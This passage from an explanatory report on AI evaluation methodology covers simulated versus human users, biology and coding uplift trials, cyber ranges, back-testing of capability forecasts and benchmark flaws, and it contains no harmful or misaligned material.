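| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

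In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, failed the identity check, and later couldn't identify the order. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the same customer, it wrote in full sentences and the conversation took three turns.

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%. At that highest rate, the agent failed almost two-fifths less often than it did with real customers.

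Simulated customers also generally rated the conversation more favorably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human higher by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so an evaluator couldn't correct its ratings by subtracting the same amount from each.

Evaluators can't rely on a more capable model to simulate people better. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators out of 100 for similarity to people, based on behaviour, ratings and task outcomes. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for people measured against other people. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. It became less polite, as intended,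 but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, and its similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a separate study of τ-bench's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

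Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of hard and moderate tasks, an agent serving real customers might succeed on 30% of the hard tasks and 70% of the moderate ones. With simulated customers, it might succeed on 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the moderate ones. Both averages are 50%, although the simulation is off by 10 percentage points on each kind of task. A match between overall scores is therefore weak evidence that a simulation works, especially if the evaluator then uses it on a harder set of tasks.

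### Resemblance and correction

Psychologists and social scientists face the same problem when they use language models in place of study participants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues describe two ways to justify the substitution in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). Many researchers show that simulated and human answers are similar in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related one. Others collect human answers for part of the new study and use them to correct the simulated results. Hullman and colleagues accept the first approach for exploring ideas, but argue that only the second can support a firm conclusion.

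They argue, in part, that simulated results can mislead even when they resemble human ones. In a replication of 156 published experiments, language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The 81% figure means little without the 83% figure, because a simulator that reported an effect every time would reproduce every real one.

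Simulated answers can replace human ones without correction only under two conditions. The model must not have seen the study's material in training, because its accuracy on familiar questions would overstate its accuracy on new ones. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

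The second condition matters a lot when evaluators compare agents. If one agent asks careful questions and another guesses, a simulated customer that gives every detail at the start will help the guesser more. The simulation could then rank the two agents wrongly, even if their average success rate is close to what it would be with human customers.

More detailed instructions can make simulated answers more convincing without making them more accurate. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used GPT to repeat 12 commercial design studies in which 3,431 people had shown where they would first click on a page to complete a task. GPT's clicks were distributed significantly differently from people's in 53% of tasks. Neither detailed personas nor a newer model with step-by-step reasoning usefully improved the match. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that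 runs a user research platform, so they have an interest in the result, but they used real studies from several organisations.

The correction needs a paired sample, which is a set of tasks that both people and simulated users attempt. In its simplest form, it is:

corrected estimate = mean of the simulated results + mean of (human result − simulated result) on the paired sample

An invented example shows how it works. An agent succeeds on 76% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. The evaluator draws another 100 tasks at random from the same source and runs each one twice, once with a person and once with a simulated user:

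| | Success with the person | Failure with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the simulated user | 54 | 20 |
| Failure with the simulated user | 8 | 18 |

On these 100 tasks, the agent succeeded 62 times with people and 74 times with simulated users, a difference of 12 percentage points. Subtracting this from 76% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

The correction removes the bias, but in this case it makes the estimate less precise. The 100 human results alone give 62% with a standard error of 4.9 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, because the person and the simulated user got different results on 28 of the 100 tasks, and that noise enters the correction. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference that avoids this loss by giving the simulated results only as much weight as they deserve:

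estimate = human mean − λ × (simulated mean on the paired tasks − simulated mean on the other tasks)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. The error here is smallest when λ is about 0.38. The estimate is then 62.8%, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Without any simulation, reaching that standard error would take about 115 human results, so the 1,100 simulated runs add about as much precision as 15 more people would.

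Gains in practice have been about this small. In one study of moral dilemmas, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as using 11,275 human decisions alone. A better simulator would help much more. If the simulated and human results in the example had differed on only 12 tasks, and the agent had succeeded with the simulated user and failed with the person on all of them, the simple correction would have been as precise as 190 human results.

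The correction applies only to the kinds of people and tasks in the paired sample. A sample of American customers can't correct an estimate for customers in India, and a correction measured with a cautious agent may be wrong for an agent that guesses. For benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then running a smaller set of tasks with people that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulated ranking doesn't hold for real users.

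When there is no human sample, simulated answers are best used to decide what to test. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used them this way in 12 cases with industry partners and described the results as directions for later human testing. One case compared two revisions of a contract. Simulated clients with detailed personas preferred the first by 17.25 percentage points, while those without personas preferred the second by 15.5 points. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal, but a company that ran only one of these simulations would not have known how much the result depended on the setup.

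### From biology questions to laboratory work

By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on question-and-answer tests of laboratory planning, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Many people took this as a sign that the models could help novices do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference with 153 novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers.

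The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues therefore added an analysis after the trial that pooled the results from all five tasks. It suggested that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so they might make people somewhat less successful or more than double their success rate.

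The forecasters had expected a ratio of 27 to 12, or 2.25. The same analysis gave an interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the three core tasks, which just includes that ratio. So although the forecasters badly overestimated how many novices would finish, the trial doesn't rule out their estimate of the models' relative benefit.

The models looked more helpful when measured by partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. An evaluator who looked only at the main measure would have missed this pattern, but reaching more steps doesn't show that people can complete the work.

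Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and trial results. Benchmark questions come from experts, who know the right terms and can recognise a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. But heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also hindered participants on one task by often recommending incorrect materials.

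### From coding tasks to working time

Software development has a similar gap. In one earlier experiment, programmers who wrote a simple web server finished 56% faster with AI help. That task was self-contained, came with visible tests, and resembled a lot of published code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, instead covered 246 real tasks that 16 developers worked on in large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI on each one.

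The researchers compared completion times with and without AI. In the table, a negative figure means that AI saved time. The last two rows come from a follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
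| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |
| Follow-up, 10 of the original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Every group of forecasters got the direction wrong, and so did the developers, even after doing the work. This is a reason to be cautious about other self-reports, such as Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. It doesn't show how large the error in those reports might be, because the tools and the work were different.

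The developers knew their code well, and their projects had high standards for quality and documentation, which left less for the AI to add. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other settings or later models. Still, the result is strong evidence that a gain on short, self-contained tasks can disappear in a demanding real project.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, but it failed because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

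If people leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured benefit shrinks. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't change the rest, so it saves 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer leaves out three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 2 of 14 hours, or 14%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to record how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering a return to fixed tasks of its own choosing, which would prevent developers from holding tasks back but make the experiment much less realistic.

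Records from ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem but don't directly measure productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, points out that code changes per engineer measure output, which can rise even if productivity doesn't. It cites data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026, in which individual gains persisted while review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster.

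### What the trials leave open

All of these trials tested models that have since been overtaken. The first developer study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about 12 times as long as 3.7 Sonnet's. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. Because trials with people take months to run, they will probably always lag behind the newest models.

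An evaluator can't assume that the gap between benchmarks and real effects has stayed the same. Some obstacles in the biology trial were model errors, which newer models may make less often. Others came from the participants' lack of hands-on skill, which improved written answers may do less to fix. Hong and colleagues also mention newer tools designed for biology and expect people to get better at using AI. They caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

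If researchers repeated the same trial with several generations of models, they could fit a relation between benchmark scores and the models' effect on people, as forecasters do between a capability index and time horizons. For now they have one large biology trial and two developer studies, the second of which is badly biased. These are enough to show that people shouldn't read real effects directly from benchmark scores, but not to estimate the effect of a model released in late 2026 from its scores.

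### Networks without defenders

Evaluators use practice networks called cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones from the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that model was the first to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range has no security staff watching for intruders, little defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. A model that would be caught within minutes on a monitored network can therefore still complete every step.

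AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker already has access to. It can't tell from this range whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much defenders matter by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker met all of its goals without defenders and none against the best defence. On a more complex company network, defence slowed the attacker to a third of its speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%, but didn't stop the attack.

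The researchers work for a security company, a university and a range provider, so some have a commercial interest in the approach. Their defenders were also artificial, and may be better or worse than a real company's security team. Still, the results varied so much with the defence that "success on a defended network" is too vague for a capability estimate. The evaluator needs to state which defences were active and what access the defenders had.

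### When the artificial version is harder

Simplifications can also make a model look less capable than it is. On τ-bench, the checking program accepts only the database state that its designers expected. When it marked a conversation as a failure, the human customer considered it a success 70.6% of the time. Customers also judged 33% of the program's successes to be failures or only partial successes. By these figures, customers judged roughly 68% of conversations successful, close to the program's 64%, but disagreed with it on almost half. The customers weren't always right either, since a person may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong booking.

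A poor simulator can have the same effect. Four models in Zhou and colleagues' study were trained specifically to imitate users or people, and the agent did worse with all of them than with real customers. The researchers attribute this to the models having trouble following complex instructions, so the agent probably failed some tasks because the simulated customer had garbled the request.

The biology trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and split the process into separate tasks, which removed much of the difficulty of a real project. But participants couldn't ask another person for help, study outside their four-hour sessions, or continue after eight weeks, which made the work harder. The net effect of these differences is unknown, so the low completion rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what novices could do in other conditions.

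A model can also fail a long simulation because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure provides little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder reports that a later version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI could have tested the industrial part separately by starting the first version beyond the office network, as in the milestone method.

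## Testing a method on results it has not seen

An evaluator can learn how large a method's errors tend to be by back-testing it, which means applying it to past data with the outcomes withheld. The evaluator first writes down the whole method, including which models to include, which curve to fit and how to set the interval around each prediction. The evaluator then removes every result the method is meant to predict, along with anything derived from those results, and runs the method, recording the predictions before comparing them with the outcomes. If the evaluator adjusts the method after seeing the errors, the withheld results have become part of the fit, and the next test needs new results.

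Forecasters can easily leave a prediction ambiguous, so that its accuracy depends on which version is graded. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a graph of future time horizons that contained an error. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), METR's 80% horizon has since grown at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the underlying model.

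### Which results to withhold

| Design | What the evaluator withholds | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Models picked at random | The method can fill gaps among models like those it has seen |
| Leaving out a family | Every model in one series or from one developer | The fitted relation carries over to another developer's models |
| Leaving out the largest size | Every model above a certain size or amount of compute | The relation holds at a larger scale |
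| Moving forward in time | Everything after a certain date | The method would have worked as a forecast |

Random hold-out usually overstates a method's accuracy because many models are closely related. A developer might release a model in three sizes, each with two reasoning settings. The six versions share training data and methods, so they tend to fall on the same side of a fitted line. If the random draw withholds one and leaves the other five in the fit, the method predicts it largely from those five. A new generation of models has no such close relatives in the data. Ho and colleagues used a random split when they found an R² of 0.85 for predicted time horizons, so their result is little evidence of how well the method would predict the next frontier model's time horizon.

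Leaving out a whole family removes the siblings, but the withheld models usually still lie between weaker and stronger models from other developers, so the method only has to interpolate. To test extrapolation, the evaluator has to withhold the largest or latest models, so that the target lies outside the range of the fit. Owen's back-test did this by predicting the benchmark scores of more capable models from those of less capable ones. Withholding the latest models is the harder test because it also exposes the method to new training techniques. How far ahead the method predicts also matters, since one that does well at two months may do badly at twelve.

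### How later information leaks in

A back-test is fair only if the method uses information that a forecaster could have had on the date of the forecast. Back-tests that use refitted indices often fail this condition. A model's ECI shifts as newer models take the same tests, so back-testing a 2025 forecast with today's ECI values brings in information from 2026. The analyst has to refit the index using only the scores available at the time, as Anthropic did when it tested for a trend break.

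Revised scores cause a similar problem, because someone who checks a 2025 forecast against current scores will be using numbers that nobody had in 2025. METR first measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It later revised this to 5 hours 20 minutes using a larger suite of tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI gave its coding agent a major upgrade and retested key models, which raised their scores significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

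Corrections to a reported result can also change a forecast's measured error. In a survey at the start of 2025, the median forecaster expected AI systems to reach 60% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the outcome as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error.

An analyst who chooses benchmarks after the results are known will tend to pick those still in use. This leaves out benchmarks that models mastered unexpectedly fast, so the back-test will make progress look easier to predict than it was. Choosing the method afterwards has a similar effect, because the lowest error among six methods is partly luck. To find out how much is luck, the evaluator needs another set of results that played no part in the choice.

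If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may have included the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that language models match the best human forecasters, because those claims come from back-tests on questions that had already been resolved, and many of the papers report leaks.

### What to compute

For quantities that double, such as time horizons, it makes sense to measure the error in doublings:

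error = log₂(measured value / predicted value)

If the measured horizon is 10 hours, predictions of 5 hours and 20 hours are each off by one doubling. If we measured error in hours instead, the high prediction would look twice as bad as the low one, and the longest horizons would dominate any average. Multiplying the error in doublings by the doubling time converts it to months. For example, if horizons double every four months, an error of half a doubling is two months.

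Percentage points work well enough for benchmark scores in the middle of the range, but they understate differences near the top, where going from 96% to 98% halves the number of failures.

An evaluator can summarise several errors by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result, called the root-mean-square error, measures the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large ones. The average of the errors with their signs kept shows whether the method tends to predict too high or too low.

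Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the method's prediction intervals. If 80% intervals are well calibrated, about 16 of 20 independent outcomes should fall inside them, though anything from 13 to 19 would be unsurprising. Evaluations have to report the width of the intervals along with coverage, because a method can cover every outcome by making its intervals very wide.

Finally, the evaluator should check whether the method beats something much simpler:

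improvement = 1 − (error of the method / error of the simple rival)

One simple guess to compare a method against is that the latest score will not change. Another is that the score will grow as it did last year, which is much harder to beat when progress is steady. An improvement of zero means that the method predicts no more accurately than the simple guess.

### A back-test on six measurements

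METR measured these six models on the task suite it used before January 2026, so the figures are comparable.

| Model | Release | Months since the first | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late-2023 version) | November 2023 | 0 | 8.5 min |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 | 9.2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 15 | 59 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 21 | 137 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 24 | 162 min |
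| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 24 | 289 min |

The method fits a least-squares line to log₂ of the horizon against release month. Fitted to the first three models, the line has a doubling time of 5.1 months and predicts a horizon of 111 minutes for August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so the error is log₂(137/111), or 0.31 doublings. When GPT-5 is added to the data and the line is refitted, the doubling time falls to 4.8 months and the prediction for November 2025 is 197 minutes. That is 0.28 doublings too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.56 too low for Opus 4.5.

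The table compares the line with two rivals. "Same growth" continues the growth rate between the last two models in the data.

| | Straight line | Same growth | No change | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 111 min | 204 min | 59 min | 137 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 197 min | 209 min | 137 min | 162 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 197 min | 209 min | 137 min | 289 min |
| Root-mean-square error, in doublings | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.95 | |

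The line is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. It improves on "no change" by 58%, but on "same growth" by only 16%. With just three outcomes, the 16% improvement could easily be luck.

The standard regression formula gives an 80% interval of 5 minutes to 38 hours for GPT-5, and 67 minutes to 9.6 hours for November. All three outcomes fall inside their intervals, but the first interval is too wide to be useful. Three out of three is also weak evidence of 80% coverage, because intervals with a true coverage of only 60% would contain all three outcomes about one time in five, even if the outcomes were independent.

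If the evaluator had instead held out one model at random, and it had been GPT-5, a line through the other five models, including the two later ones, would have given 134 minutes, an error of 2%. The forward test on the same model missed by 19%. If the evaluator had kept the forward test but used the 214 minutes that METR's January suite gives for GPT-5, the error would have tripled to 0.95 doublings, even though the method and the model were the same.

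Even the forward test is slightly generous. It gives the line each model's release month, which nobody knew when the earlier models came out.

### Apollo's forecast for early 2026

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the MATS training programme have published both a back-test and a forecast. Their paper, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), compares six ways to predict the best score on a benchmark at a given time. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly from that input with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a general score with a straight line, then convert it to the benchmark score with a sigmoid.

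They tried two general scores, PC-1 and Elo. PC-1 is a weighted combination of benchmark results, with the weights chosen so that this single number captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Elo comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer.

The back-test used 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. To avoid leaks, they left the target benchmark out of PC-1 and calculated PC-1's weights only from models available at that point, at least when they tested the general scores separately. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for frontier models, in percentage points.

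| General score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The route from date through PC-1 did best, but the researchers chose the runner-up, from date through Elo. They used date because developers had stopped publishing the training compute of most frontier models. They used Elo because nearly all public frontier models had a rating, whereas PC-1 requires a full set of benchmark results for every model. The 1.3-point gap between the two routes was also small, given how few frontier models there were to test on.

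The forecasts covered three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem and pass tests it can't see. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges. RE-Bench has seven AI research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench separately for a simple scaffold ("low elicitation") and for the best public scaffolds ("high elicitation"). At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The next table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the survey's median forecasts and the outcomes Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025.

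| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the start of 2025 | 71.7% | 35% | 0.61 |
| Apollo, low elicitation | 54% | 55% | 0.73 |
| Apollo, high elicitation | 87% | 66% | no forecast |
| Median of 421 survey forecasters | 88% | 62% | 1.1 |
| Best score at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 82% | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, an error a third smaller than that of a forecast of no change. The high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, but a forecast of no change would have missed by 47 points. The Cybench outcome matches the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of the 40 challenges.

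The RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low, only slightly better than a forecast of no change, while the survey median was almost exact. The outcome is somewhat uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Graders also have to check that the scores they compare use the same scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 0.62, but that is the share of runs passed, so it doesn't show that the forecast of 0.73 was too high.

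The low-elicitation forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified was also much too low. The nearest match is the benchmark's official "bash-only" test, which runs every model with the same simple agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) records a best score of 76.8%, almost 23 points above the forecast. The match isn't perfect, because the leading models in that test reasoned at length before acting, and Apollo's simple setup did not use that technique. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored this technique.

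The back-test gave little warning of errors this large. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the forecast extended almost a year ahead. The back-test also used mostly question-and-answer benchmarks, while the forecast was about agents.

Apollo's predicted dates give another way to score the forecast. The median forecast was that high-elicitation agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an unofficial list, shows Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, so the median date was about a month early. Scores on RE-Bench reached 1 about a year before the median date of December 2026. This was within the interval, but the interval spanned nearly eight years.

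For 90% on Cybench, the median was also December 2026, and the interval began in April. According to AI World, Mythos Preview solved every challenge on the first attempt, which puts the outcome at the very start of the interval. Opus 4.6 had reached about 100% in February, apparently with up to 30 attempts per challenge. If that result counts, the outcome came before the interval began.

### The flaws of SWE-bench Verified

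Progress was faster than most of the forecasts in the table, but on SWE-bench Verified the forecasts from Apollo and the survey were both too high for the best agents. *AI 2027* also overestimated, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. When separate forecasts miss in the same direction on one benchmark, the benchmark itself is worth examining.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, for example because they required a function name that the task never mentioned. Others checked for features that the task description left out.

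If those 82 tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 83.6%. Apollo's forecast of 87% would have been too high however good the agents became, and the best score of 80.9% would be close to the maximum. Apollo's curve had a ceiling of 100%, so it could not level off at 83.6%.

Later results rule out such a hard limit. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports scores from one simple agent setup. The best models of late 2025 got about 76%, and Claude Opus 5 got 97% by September 2026. At 97%, Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

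It may have done so partly from memory. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

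The flaws therefore lower the scores of a model that has never seen the solutions, while contamination raises scores. Nobody knows the net effect for the models of late 2025. Either way, Apollo's forecast of the published score was 6 points too high, but we can't tell from this benchmark whether Apollo also overestimated the agents' ability to fix real software.

The flawed tasks are in both the outcome and the scores that Apollo fitted its curve to, so an evaluator who removes them would have to rescore the old models on the sound tasks, refit the curve and make the forecast again. Dropping the benchmark because the forecast missed would be another case of choosing the test after seeing the result. A newer benchmark may not be sound either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of it after frontier scores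 had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Simulated data with a known answer

Real back-tests have few outcomes to check against, and those outcomes can be wrong. Simulated data avoid both problems. The analyst chooses a true value, generates artificial results from it with realistic noise, and runs the estimator on them as if they were real. After a thousand repetitions, the analyst checks whether the estimates centre on the true value and whether the 95% intervals contain it about 95% of the time.

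For example, suppose horizons truly double every four months, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings. With six models released on the dates in the worked example, a straight-line fit gives a doubling time between about 3.5 and 4.7 months in 95% of the artificial datasets. If the analyst's code gave five months on average, or its intervals contained the true value only 70% of the time, the code or the formula would be wrong. This test can catch errors like the one METR corrected in its curve fit in March 2026.

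Simulation can also show that the data are insufficient to answer the question. Benchmark scores, like the short training runs that Shen and colleagues studied, may not reveal where a curve levels off. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 84% can both fit scores of 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% to within a point, but predict 88% and 78%, respectively, for the same later model. An analyst can find this out before making a forecast by generating data from the 84% curve and trying to recover its ceiling.

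A successful simulation shows that the estimator works if its assumptions hold, but it can't show that they do hold, because the analyst built them into the data. Suppose the doubling time really fell from seven months to four when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. A straight line fitted to data from the same six dates would give an average doubling time of 5.4 months, and its forecast for a year after the last model would be about half the true horizon. Even if the analyst knew the exact size of the noise, the 95% intervals for the growth rate would contain the current rate in only about 5% of datasets. The analyst could simulate such a change to see how much error it would cause, but only real measurements can show whether it happened.

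## What a single successful check establishes

One correct prediction, such as OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, is almost no evidence of how rarely a method fails, though forecasters often cite one to defend their method. It can be evidence for the method over a rival, but often weaker evidence than people expect. It supports the method mainly under conditions like those in which the prediction was checked.

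### How often the method misses

The formula that bounds a model's success rate after n straight failures also bounds a method's miss rate after n straight hits, if the checks are independent. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate m is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Hits without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

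A single successful check is compatible with a method that misses 19 times out of 20. To show with 95% confidence that a method misses less than 5% of the time, an evaluator needs 59 successful checks and no misses.

The bound is a worst case, and an evaluator who already knows something about similar methods can make a better estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends including that knowledge in the calculation, because cautious upper bounds can lead to worse decisions later. For example, an evaluator might expect a miss rate of about 20%, with as much confidence as ten earlier checks would justify. One hit then lowers the expected rate only to 18%. This estimate is far below the bound of 95%, but it comes almost entirely from what the evaluator believed before the check.

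Combining several upper bounds exaggerates the risk further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If an estimate depends on two methods, each with ten hits and no misses, combining their separate bounds of 26% gives a bound of 45% on the chance that at least one will miss. But the evaluator could also treat the record as ten pairs of checks without a miss, which gives a bound of 26% for the pair.

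Dependence between checks, by contrast, makes the bound too low. Successive models from one developer share data and training methods, and evaluators often test them on the same tasks. A fitted relation that works for one model will therefore probably work for the next, and a change in training methods can make several predictions wrong at once. In an extreme case, ten hits might come from two developers with five models each, where the predictions for a developer's models are either all right or all wrong. The ten hits then count as two, and the upper bound is 78% instead of 26%.

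### Choosing between two forecasts

Even one result can help an evaluator choose between methods. Suppose two methods both predict a median horizon of 20 hours for Model X. The narrow forecast has a 95% range of a factor of 1.5 each way, or 13 to 30 hours. The wide one has a factor of 4, or 5 to 80 hours. Both are log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviations of the logarithms are:

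σ₁ = ln(1.5)/1.96 = 0.207 for the narrow forecast

σ₂ = ln(4)/1.96 = 0.707 for the wide forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the result was under one forecast than under the other. If x is ln(measured horizon/20 hours), each forecast gives the result a probability density of e^(−x²/(2σ²))/(σ√(2π)). Dividing the narrow forecast's density by the wide one's gives:

likelihood ratio = (σ₂/σ₁) × e^(−(x²/2) × (1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²)) ≈ 3.4 × e^(−10.7x²)

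When the measured horizon is exactly 20 hours, x is zero and the ratio is 3.4, the strongest support any result can give the narrow forecast.

| Measured horizon | Forecast that the result favours |
|---|---|
| 20 h | Narrow, by 3.4 to 1 |
| 24 h | Narrow, by 2.4 to 1 |
| 28 h | Neither |
| 30 h | Wide, by 1.7 to 1 |
| 40 h | Wide, by 50 to 1 |
| 60 h | Wide, by over 100,000 to 1 |

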